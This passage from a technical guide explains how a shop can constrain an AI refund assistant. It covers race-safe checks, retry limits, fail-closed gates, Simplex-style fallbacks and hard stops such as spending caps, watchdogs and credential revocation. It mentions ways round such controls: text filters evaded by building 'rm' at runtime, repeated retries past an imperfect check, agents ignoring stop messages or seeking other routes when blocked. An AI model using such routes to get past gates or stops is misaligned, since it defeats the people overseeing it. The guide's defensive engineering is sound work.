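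Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B and AgentSpec, 84.1% of the retail runs obeyed the rules and 37.4% of the tasks were completed. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. The team wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have obtained better results because its conditions can be any Python function. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds on ordinary tasks, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with neither.

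### When two valid refunds break the limit

Agent-C's design assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a check, which a shop can't count on. Suppose the customer opens two chat windows and asks for a $20 refund in each. Order 7731 has $34 left to refund, so the shop can grant either request but not both.

| Step | Chat A | Chat B | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads $50, finds 50 + 20 = 70, allows | | $50 |
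| 2 | | Gate reads $50, finds 50 + 20 = 70, allows | $50 |
| 3 | Shop pays $20 | | $70 |
| 4 | | Shop pays $20 | $90 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the shop has now refunded $90 on an $84 order. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 tasks. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes and merging separate tools into one together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

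Two simultaneous refunds can exceed the shop's $200 daily cap even if they are for different orders. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two members each transfer 1 credit from their own accounts at the same time, and the team's total reaches 11. The database doesn't make either transfer wait because they change different accounts. Refunds on two orders also change different records, so the shop has to coordinate all refunds to the same customer to protect the cap.

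Peng and Wu propose that competing operations must produce the same outcome as running them one at a time in some order, with each checked against the records as they stand just before it takes effect. In a test with 256 competing operations, methods that met this standard let 50 through, while a gate that checked first and wrote later let through 79 on average. Cedar, an existing program for evaluating access rules, did no better when it received the budget figure along with the request.

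### Closing the gap

One remedy is a *lock*, which gives one process exclusive use of a record until that process finishes. Chat B's gate then waits until chat A's refund is recorded, reads $70, and rejects the second $20. A single lock for the whole shop would be safe, but the shop could process only one refund at a time. A lock per order is enough for the $84 limit, but the daily cap needs a lock per customer.

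Another remedy is a *version check*. Each order record has a version number that increases with every change. If the gate read version 17, the database accepts the refund only if the record is still at version 17.

The gate can also put the rule into the command that changes the record:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 20
WHERE id = '7731' AND refunded + 20 <= paid;
```

If two chats send this command at once, the PostgreSQL database makes the second command wait for the first and then tests the condition again. Because 70 + 20 is more than 84, the second command changes nothing. Before paying, the program must check whether the command changed a record.

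For rules that need several commands, databases offer *transactions*, groups of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction doesn't always prevent races like this one, though many programmers assume it does. That depends on its isolation level, which sets how strictly the database separates transactions that run at the same time. At the strictest level, called serializable, the result is the same as if the transactions had run one by one. When transactions conflict, the database cancels one and the program has to try again.

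Many databases use a weaker level by default. *Alone Together* (2017) cites a study of 67 open-source web applications in which this put 13% of the invariants at risk. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) showed in *ACIDRain* that attackers can exploit the weakness by sending many requests at once. Their slides for the paper report 22 new vulnerabilities, potentially affecting more than two million online shops.

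*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) found that many common invariants, though not all, can be maintained without coordination. If each refund must be at most $100, for example, two valid refunds can't combine to break the rule. A limit on their sum does need coordination, because two refunds that each fit within the limit can exceed it together.

An outside company usually handles the payment, so the shop's database can't include it in a transaction. The shop can instead reserve the money first. The program uses the command above to raise the recorded total by $20 before it sends the payment. If the payment definitely fails, the program lowers the total again. If the program doesn't know whether the payment went through, it should leave the reservation in place until it finds out.

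Reservations also help when a person has to approve a refund. Suppose an employee receives a request to approve $30 on order 7731, and a $20 refund goes out while she is at lunch. Approving the request was reasonable when it would have brought the order's total refunds to $50, but it would now bring them to $70. The gate can check the rule again after she approves, which may block the refund she approved, or it can reserve the $30 when it sends her the request, in which case it would reject the $20 refund.

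### Harmless changes that trigger a block

A version check fails after any change to a record, including irrelevant ones. If a courier adds a delivery note to order 7731 between the check and the refund, the version goes from 17 to 18 and the database rejects a valid refund.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 16 operations used in running computer systems, such as restarting a job or releasing a data snapshot, and altered the records just before each write. Some alterations, such as a failed validation, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit field, were harmless.

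| Check | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| The record's version hasn't changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| The rule still holds, tested in the write itself | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

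The 80% figure depends on the test's mix of harmless changes, because the version check blocked those that altered the record and let through those that happened elsewhere. The lock did best because it made the competing change wait until the operation finished.

A separate check did no better than no check because the team forced every change to land between the check and the write. When up to 16 programs made changes at random times, the separate check failed in at most 0.2% of attempts, since that gap usually lasted well under a millisecond. A shop with honest customers might never notice the problem, but it would occur more often if customers knew about it. Speed is no reason to accept the risk, because the safe methods all took about a millisecond or less.

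Testing the rule in the write has a drawback too, because it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their rules didn't mention, such as an approval that had expired. The rule-based check let all five through, while the version check stopped three because they changed the same record. The other two involved data in other tables, and no method based on the record or its version caught them. For a rare and very harmful action, a shop might accept some unnecessary blocks to protect against forgotten conditions.

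The source of the version number also matters. When the model supplied it in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none in the same test when the surrounding program remembered the number. Phi-4-mini, one of the small models tested, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed.

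In a further experiment, an operation deletes a file only if no other record refers to it, and the references are stored in a separate table. Checking for references within the delete command worked if the reference was already there. If another program was adding a reference at that moment, the command failed to detect it in all 100 trials. The failures stopped when both programs had to lock the file's record first. The shop would have the same problem with its refund total if it kept refunds in their own table and added them up for each check. The gate would have to lock the order before adding them up, and every other program that issues refunds would have to lock it first too.

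Zheng and colleagues designed the operations, the rules and the program that scored the outcomes, so these rates apply to their test and not to any live system. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to live systems because it follows from how the methods work.

### Wrapper, tool or database

The shop can check an invariant in the database, in the refund tool, or in a *wrapper*, which is code around the model that intercepts its tool calls. AgentSpec, Agent-C and the airline gates are all wrappers.

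| | Wrapper | Refund tool | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Conversation, login session and earlier tool calls | The call and the shop's records | The stored values |
| Who is subject to the rule | This assistant | Everyone who uses the tool | Every program that writes to the database |
| Check and write in one step | Usually not | Yes, with a transaction | Yes |
| To change a rule | Edit the wrapper's rules | Change and retest the tool | Change the database's definition |

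A rule about the conversation belongs in the wrapper, because only a gate there can check, for example, whether the assistant looked up the returns policy before it proposed a refund. The $84 limit and the daily cap are better placed in the tool, where the check and the reservation can run in the same transaction. The same limits would then apply to staff who issue refunds through the shop's own website. *Reason Less, Verify More* advises against adding a gate that only duplicates a tool's own checks, and the bug in its retail gates shows that a second copy of a rule can introduce new errors.

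Peng and Wu point out that when rules are written into a tool's code, the people responsible for policy can't easily read them, and each change requires a programmer. Their prototype, MasuGate, keeps the rules in a separate readable file, while each tool declares which records it reads and changes. The system uses these declarations to decide what to lock, so a record left out of a declaration isn't protected. For a shop with four refund rules, well-commented code in the tool is probably enough.

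A database constraint such as `CHECK (refunded <= paid)` can serve as a last line of defence, because the database then refuses any change that would break the limit, including one from a faulty script. But the constraint checks only the recorded total, which can differ from what the shop has actually refunded. Suppose both chats read $50, work out a new total of $70 and write "70" into the record. Both writes satisfy the constraint, although the shop has refunded $90. The command shown earlier avoids this by adding 20 to the current total. According to *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions*, web developers often build their own locks and checks instead of using the database's transactions.

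### Why every route has to pass the check

Wherever the rule is enforced, it holds only if every action it covers is checked against it. Suppose an employee refunds $34 on order 7731 through the payment company's own website. The shop's database still shows only $50 in refunds, so the gate allows the assistant's $30 refund. The total reaches $114, even though the assistant followed the procedure and the gate's arithmetic was right. Peng and Wu exclude such cases from MasuGate's guarantee, along with direct database changes and administrative scripts, unless they use the same locks and records.

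To prevent this, the shop can make its refund tool the only program with permission to send refunds, and have staff use it as well. If that isn't practical, the payment company's refund notices should update the total automatically, but the gate will use an outdated total until each notice arrives.

The problem is harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs. AgentSpec's rules for such agents search the program's text for strings such as `rm`, the command that deletes files. A program can delete files without containing that string, either by using Python's own deletion functions or by assembling "rm" from two pieces while it runs. A list of forbidden text will always have gaps like these. Denying the agent's user account permission to delete the files closes them all, because every method of deletion goes through the operating system. The refund assistant has no payment credentials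 for the same reason.

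## What the system does when a check fails

When the gate rejects the $60 refund on order 7731, no money moves, but the customer still needs an answer. The program around the model can respond in five ways.

The system can *reject with a reason*, which ends the attempt. This fits when no other proposal could pass, such as when the customer has disputed the charge with the bank. The program should supply the reason for the failed refund, because a model that isn't given one may tell the customer something false.

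The system can let the model *retry with feedback*, which fits when the model has or can look up the information it needs to correct the mistake. Before a retry, the gate should report every failure it can find, not just the first, so that a code fence doesn't hide text that is too long, as happened in Verma's study. If the feedback names a limit, such as "only $34 left", the model may propose exactly $34, which will pass even if the shop owes the customer $20.

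*Repair by code* means that ordinary code corrects the proposal and then runs every check again. It is suitable only if the proposal has one possible meaning. Code can safely remove a code fence, turn the text "60" into a number or put "Not_delivered" into lower case. Clamping $60 to $34 or filling in a missing order number doesn't meet this condition.

The program can also *fall back* to a simpler method. The shop might have a web form where the customer picks an item and a reason, and code works out the refund from the order record. The form can't process a complaint written in the customer's own words, but it still works when the model keeps failing or its provider is offline.

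Finally, the program can pass the case to a person when the decision needs judgement or the proposal is alarming. The employee should see the proposal, the failed rule and the records that the gate used, because the model's summary may repeat its mistake. At five minutes per case, one employee can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day. If the gate sends 150 a day, the queue grows by 54 cases a day, and customers at the back wait so long that the effect is much the same as a refusal.

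### A limit on retries

A model that doesn't correct its mistake on the next attempt seldom corrects it later. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small language models serve simulated customers, with up to three attempts at each step. Of 2,414 runs of one or more consecutive rejections, more than 95% ended after the first rejection. In 28 conversations, the check rejected the model's attempts three times in a row for the same reason, and only one of those conversations succeeded.

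Retries are also risky if the check itself has an error rate, as a learned guardrail does. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly admits a bad proposal with probability α. If the model submits k different bad proposals and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

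> 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

When α is 5%, this probability is 14% for three attempts, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. It rises less if the check tends to make the same error on every attempt. In the worst case it is kα, capped at 1.

Repeating a rejected proposal to a deterministic gate gains nothing, but the model can try a different amount. If the records for order 7731 are right, the gate allows at most $34 however often the model tries. But if a branch has refunded another $30 and not yet entered it, only $4 is left, and any retry might propose an amount between $4 and $34, which the gate would wrongly allow. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that, for the worst possible proposer, the probability that the system executes a bad proposal equals the probability that the set of actions the gate would allow contains any bad one. The shop should therefore focus on keeping its records accurate, since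 a retry limit only reduces the risk.

The shop could set the following responses, with a maximum of two retries per customer request across all types of error.

| What the gate finds | Severity if the shop acted on it | Could the shop undo it? | Response | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON inside a code fence | None | Nothing to undo | Code removes the fence and reruns every check | 0 |
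| "Sixty dollars" as text | Low: the payment fails | Nothing to undo | Return all errors to the model | Up to 2, then the web form |
| $60 when $34 is left | Low: $26 too much | Probably, by charging the same customer | Return the failed rule and the order's history | 1, then a person |
| $840 | High | Doubtful | Pass to a person | 0 |
| Another customer's order | High: the wrong person gets the money | Doubtful | Show the customer a list of their own orders and log the attempt | 0 |
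| A charge in dispute | High: the customer may get the money twice | Depends on the bank | Reject with a reason | 0 |

The severity of a failure matters even though every retry goes through the same checks. A proposal of $840 suggests that the model has badly misinterpreted the conversation, so its next proposal may be wrong in a way that the gate can't detect. Several such failures in a row may be a reason to halt the assistant altogether, which the next section covers.

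When the model reaches the limit on rejected proposals, the program must refuse the last one too. Sah and colleagues instead accepted the last proposal after three rejections so that their simulated conversations could continue. In a live shop, that rule would let a model issue any refund by proposing it three times.

### When the check itself breaks

If the order database stops responding, the gate can't check how much the shop has already refunded. A *fail-closed* system then refuses the refund, while a *fail-open* system pays it unchecked. The airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also fail open when they hit an error of their own.

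Refunds should fail closed, even though failing open can look less expensive. If the assistant proposes 30 refunds an hour, 2% of them break a rule and each violation costs $50, failing open costs 30 × 0.02 × $50, or $30, an hour. Failing closed for an hour leaves 30 customers waiting and, at five minutes per case, gives the staff two and a half hours of extra work. But the 2% comes from normal operation, and the loss could be far larger if customers learn that the shop pays every refund during an outage, or if someone finds a message that crashes the gate. A check on the length of a chat reply, by contrast, can fail open. The choice is harder where refusing also does harm, as when a heating controller rejects every command on a freezing night.

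Programs often fail open by accident, because a programmer forgot what happens after an error. This version fails closed:

```python
try:
    verdict = gate(tool, args, state)
except Exception:
    verdict = "reject: check unavailable"

if verdict == "allow":
    execute(tool, args)
```

The last two lines issue the refund only if the verdict is exactly "allow". If they issued it for any verdict other than a rejection, a half-finished check that left the verdict empty would lead to a payment. The database look-up also needs a time limit, because a check that never finishes raises no error.

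### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A check can detect a fault correctly and still bring a system down, depending on what the program does next. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, and on 18 November 2025 visitors to those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file that its machines reload every few minutes. The file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that a trained model uses to judge whether the request comes from a bot. It normally had about 60 features, and the program reserved memory for at most 200. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the limit.

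The program detected that the file was too large but did not handle the resulting error. It crashed, and requests that depended on the bot module failed. An older version, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules that blocked bots therefore blocked many legitimate visitors.

At first, the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network could recover and fail again every five minutes. The engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped generating new files and restored an earlier, good one. Most traffic flowed normally again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. The machines had been running on a good file just before the outage, so code that kept the old file when the new one failed would probably have prevented most of the outage.

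Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a broader repair plan in December, after a second outage hit 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now use the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Otherwise, its teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or fail closed.

The shop can treat its own settings this way. If a new settings file arrives without a refund limit, the gate keeps the old $100 limit and alerts the staff. The gate can't reuse an old refund total, because a total of $50 this morning may be $80 by now. It also mustn't treat a missing total as zero, as the older Cloudflare program did with its bot scores, because order 7731 would then appear to have the full $84 left to refund.

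### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simple fallback. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes one such design, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. The monitor can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

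*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that engineers have proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then goes through the list once to check the order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list therefore always ends up correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

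This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. In physical control, a monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct, so Sha instead checks whether the system would remain stable after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range in which the secondary one can fly it stably. Wan and colleagues' definition of an acceptable action likewise requires that the action leave the fallback able to take over.

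Recent work applies the pattern to learned agents. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, such agents form the high-performance tier, validated algorithms form the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt such safety concepts to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than from broken hardware. For a language-model component to have a Simplex-style fallback, the following has to be true:

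- A simple method can do the essential part of the job. It can do less than the model, since *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers needn't offer equivalent functions. The refund form qualifies because a refund comes down to an order, an amount and a reason. An assistant that drafts legal advice has no comparable substitute, so it can only refuse or call a person.
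- The monitor can recognise trouble in time from data that the model doesn't control. It can see that a refund exceeds the amount paid, but the false story about the cracked lamp would never trigger the switch.
- The simple method can take over from whatever situation the model leaves behind. If the model has already promised the customer $60 in the chat, the form will still limit the refund to $34, but someone has to deal with the broken promise.
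- The model can't damage the fallback. Sha calls this condition *protection*. The form should read the order record directly and not rely on the model's summary of the conversation.
- The fallback works reliably and soon enough under the faults that the shop expects. If the model's provider goes offline, every customer may need the form at the same moment, so the shop has to test it under that load.

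Unlike an aircraft, which needs a command at every moment, the refund assistant can pause for an hour without the shop losing money on the order. A customer with a valid claim does have to wait, though.

### When blocking doesn't complete the task

Stopping a bad action still leaves the customer's request unresolved. Sah and colleagues measured what happens next in 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, the model acted without a verifier. In two other setups, the same model also planned each step and judged each proposed action, and one of these setups included the policy rules in the verifier's prompt. The verifiers were therefore language models, but the count of interventions also includes tool errors, such as failed schema checks.

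With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. Yet in most settings, the rate of *safe completion*, meaning tasks completed correctly without any violation, was below 5%. The table compares the baseline with the verifier that had the policy rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
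|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents failed most tasks in every arrangement. Their rates of safe completion were even lower without a verifier, so blocking can't explain the low rates. The clearest drawback of the verifiers was the extra computing, since the arrangements with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

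With GPT-OSS-20B, almost every completed task still included a violation that got past the verifier. In the shop, most of that model's violations involved invented customer or order identifiers. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from, so they propose code that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. The refund assistant avoids part of this problem by taking the customer's identity from the login session.

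Across the arrangements with a verifier, the models completed 21.3% of tasks in conversations without any errors, 18.7% in conversations with only verifier rejections, and 7.7% in conversations with both rejections and tool errors. Difficult tasks probably produce more of both, so the errors may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the drop is a reason to use code to fix badly formed calls where possible, before the model has to deal with a policy rejection as well.

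Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They found no independent replication of the τ-bench figures and rated the certainty of the finding "Very Low". Two other benchmarks show a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks, though an agent designed for safety narrowed it considerably in one of them. Blocked agents may try another route to the same goal, so Dantas and colleagues recommend that a system respond to a violation with a safe alternative plan.

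### Plans that guide recovery

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that prepares such a plan before the agent acts. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a plan as a chart of tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to follow.
2. Dafny, a program that checks proofs automatically, tests whether every call meets the tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the policy. If a test fails, the model receives the specific error and revises the plan, up to eight times.
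3. The model carries out the plan. Before each tool call, a deterministic monitor checks the call against the written rules and blocks it if it would break one.
4. After a block, the model sees the remaining steps of the plan and looks for a permitted one.

For example, an airline may forbid cancelling a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it. If a plan looks up the booking time and cancels without checking for flown segments, Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. If no plan passes every test within the limit, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan, adds warnings about the unverified rules and relies on the monitor to enforce them.

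He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Counting only tasks completed without a violation, Soteria's success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best baseline, and none of its runs violated the specifications. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90.4% of cases with Soteria and at most 46.5% with the other methods. The absence of violations is nearly guaranteed, as with the gate that Sankar and colleagues tested. The team also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these benchmarks unusually well.

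The team added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, which gives a better idea of whether blocking stops an agent from finishing:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini, completed | GPT-5.4-mini, without violation | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
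| Plus monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

When the team switched on the monitor, Gemini's violations disappeared and it still completed 62% of the tasks. So a model with a plan to follow can recover from blocks without completing fewer tasks overall. But the team didn't test the same monitor without a plan, so it's unclear how much of the recovery was due to the plan. The results may also differ from those of Sah and colleagues because He and colleagues used newer models and a monitor made of code. Even without a guardrail, the newer models safely completed 20% to 47% of the shop tasks, compared with at most 2.6% in the earlier study.

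The benefit was smaller on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, and 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Some tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce this by blocking calls, so Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the step.

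Soteria costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan whenever the user replies. The average airline task with Opus cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without guardrails. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as running without guardrails. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours per benchmark.

The planning stage also shows which errors retries can fix. When the model could build its plan from verified sub-plans, such as a standard cancellation procedure, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries. When it had to write the whole plan from scratch, 38 of 60 passed. With sub-plans, the remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which the model could correct from the error message. Without sub-plans, policy errors tended to persist across attempts. This supports allowing the refund assistant more retries for a badly formed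 amount than for one that exceeds the $84 limit.

A shop with one consequential tool can get some of the same guidance without a proof checker. Its refund procedure has four steps: find the order, work out what the shop owes for the item, ask the customer to confirm, and pay. When the gate rejects the $60 refund, the program can return the failed rule and the model's remaining options, which are to recalculate the amount from the item's price or pass the case to an employee.

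## Hard stops that halt an operation

A faulty assistant can do damage even if all its proposals pass the gate. Suppose that after a software update, the refund assistant misclassifies delivery questions as complaints and offers each customer a refund of up to $100. Most customers confirm, and the gate allows these refunds because each goes to a different person and is less than the price of the order. To end this, the shop needs a *hard stop*, a mechanism that halts the operation without relying on the model and keeps it halted until an authorised person restarts it.

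The most the shop can lose before the stop takes effect is

> refunds per minute × largest refund × minutes until the stop.

If an assistant issues 20 refunds a minute of up to $100 each, it can make 300 refunds worth $30,000 before a person who takes 15 minutes to react stops it. An automatic cap of $5,000 would stop it after 50 refunds of $100, which takes 2.5 minutes. If the refunds are only $10 each, the cap takes 25 minutes to trigger, so the person stops the assistant first, after $3,000. A rate limit of two refunds a minute gives the person more time, because the assistant can then refund at most $3,000 in 15 minutes.

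Any stop is too slow to prevent a single disastrous action, such as the nine-second deletion of a company's database described in the next section. Such an action can only be prevented by a check that runs before it.

### What triggers the stop

The simplest triggers are limits. The program around the model has to keep the counts, because the model might miscount. A *step limit* caps the number of tool calls in one conversation. If a refund normally takes six calls, a limit of 25 ends a conversation in which the model keeps repeating the same look-up. A *spending limit* caps what the assistant pays out, or what the shop pays for the model's computing. A *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given time.

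A spending limit needs a time window. At the 30 refunds an hour assumed earlier and an average of $40 each, the assistant normally pays out $1,200 an hour. A cap of $5,000 in any 60 minutes allows about four times that, while a cap of $5,000 a day would stop the assistant after little more than four hours of normal business. Even the hourly cap could trigger wrongly after Christmas, when 150 refunds an hour would come to $6,000. Staff would then have to take over the refunds, which at five minutes per case would add 12.5 hours of work every hour. The shop can raise the cap before busy days and alert the staff at, say, $3,000. It also needs a daily cap, because a fault that pays out $4,900 an hour would never reach the hourly one.

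All copies of the assistant must share one counter. If ten copies each enforce their own $5,000 cap, the shop's real limit is $50,000. The program can reserve the money before paying, as it does for the total on each order:

```python
def reserve_from_budget(amount, db):
    with db.exclusive("refund_budget") as budget:
        if budget.stopped:
            return "stopped"
        if budget.reserved_in_last(minutes=60) + amount > 5000:
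            budget.stopped = True
            alert_staff()
            return "stopped"
        budget.reserve(amount)
        return "ok"
```

The `stopped` value is stored in the database, so restarting the assistant's program doesn't clear it. This function never sets it back to false.

A *circuit breaker* counts failures instead of money. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as a way to stop a program from calling a service that keeps failing. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that requests get through. If the shop put a breaker in front of the payment company, it could work like this:

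| State | What happens to a refund request | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the payment company, and the breaker counts failures | Five failures within a minute: the breaker opens |
| Open | It fails immediately | 30 seconds pass: the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few requests go through as a trial | Three successes in a row: the breaker closes. Any failure: it opens again and the wait restarts |

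The half-open state keeps a recovering service from receiving all the delayed requests at once. Microsoft suggests lengthening the wait if the fault persists, for example from a few seconds to a few minutes. It also warns against using one breaker for several independent providers. If the shop pays refunds through two companies, a fault at one shouldn't block refunds through the other.

The standard circuit breaker uses a timer and switches itself back on after successful trial requests, so it isn't a hard stop. This works for an outage at the payment company, where a successful trial is good evidence that the service has recovered. But trial refunds would also succeed for the assistant that refunds people without cause, because the payment company pays them whether or not the shop owes the money. The breaker would then close and the losses would resume. Microsoft's pattern includes a manual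 override that lets an administrator force the breaker open or reset it. For faults in the assistant, the shop can remove the timer and require a person to reset the breaker.

A *watchdog timer* triggers when an expected signal fails to arrive. Suppose a separate program checks for unusual refund patterns and sends a signal, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. If that program freezes, the watchdog stops refunds after 30 seconds without a heartbeat. The program should send the heartbeat only after it finishes a round of checks. Otherwise, it could keep sending heartbeats while the part that does the checking is stuck.

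The watchdog can fail too, so the shop can use a payment credential that expires after a minute and have the watchdog renew it only while heartbeats arrive. If the watchdog crashes, payments stop within a minute. Many watchdogs automatically restart a frozen program, which is fine as long as payments stay off afterward. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so an assistant that pays out 20 unjustified refunds a minute could still send its heartbeats on time.

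A manual switch covers problems that the automatic checks don't measure. An employee might see customers posting online about free refunds long before the refund total looks unusual. But people don't always use a switch, even an obvious one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The shop should therefore name someone responsible for the switch at each hour and make clear that nobody will be blamed for pressing it on a reasonable suspicion.

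### What the stop covers

A stop can end one conversation, halt the whole assistant, or block every program that sends refunds. The choice depends on what the shop can tell about the fault from the trigger. If the gate rejects five proposals in one conversation, the shop should end only that conversation, because halting the whole assistant would let one hostile customer deprive everyone else of it. When total refunds across all conversations reach $5,000, the shop can't tell which conversations are at fault, so it has to stop refunds in all of them.

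The stop should also halt anything that would continue the harm. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* says that in a complex installation, an emergency stop must also halt connected equipment if it would be dangerous to keep it running. In the shop, halting the model isn't enough if another program keeps paying refunds already in the queue.

A stop can target only the cases that the system's records distinguish. Perez describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, the shop can't halt refunds for just one warehouse's goods unless it records the warehouse for each order.

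### How the stop takes effect

A message telling the model to "stop all refunds" isn't a hard stop, because the model may misread it, ignore it or receive it too late, since a model reads new text only between steps. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested such messages on five agents from three vendors. The servers the agents were using told them to leave, slow down or take care. Whether the agents complied depended strongly on the model, and the warnings to take care never reached the user. The study recommends ending the process and revoking its credentials when an agent must stop.

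The term "kill switch" can be confusing. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines it as a device whose ability to halt a process belongs to the environment and not to the process itself. But the "external kill switches" it studies are texts on web pages or in tool outputs, which work only if the agent reads and acts on them. They might help a website owner who has no other control over a visiting agent, but the shop runs its own assistant and can use stronger methods.

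Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists four places where existing security tools can enforce a decision: identity, network, endpoint (the computer that runs the agent) and data. Each of them gives the shop a way to stop refunds, with a different gap:

| Place | How the shop stops refunds | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Revoke the payment credential | Payments under another credential, or until the old one expires |
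| Network | Block the connection to the payment company | Payments the company has already received, or that take another route |
| Endpoint | End the assistant's process | Queued refunds, or a copy that another program restarts |
| Data | Set `stopped` in the shop's database | Payments by any program that doesn't check it |

In Tallam's design, an action must pass every check that applies to it before it can go ahead. Tallam works at a company in this field and has tested the core of the decision program, but not a full system with live agents. Still, using more than one method makes sense because each has different gaps. The shop could first set the database value, which is quick and affects only refunds, and then revoke the credential in case some program doesn't check the value.

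Revoking a credential does not always stop an operation immediately, because some services accept a temporary credential until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If the credential remains valid for ten more minutes, a faulty assistant that makes 20 payments of $100 each minute can still pay out $20,000. Short-lived credentials reduce this amount.

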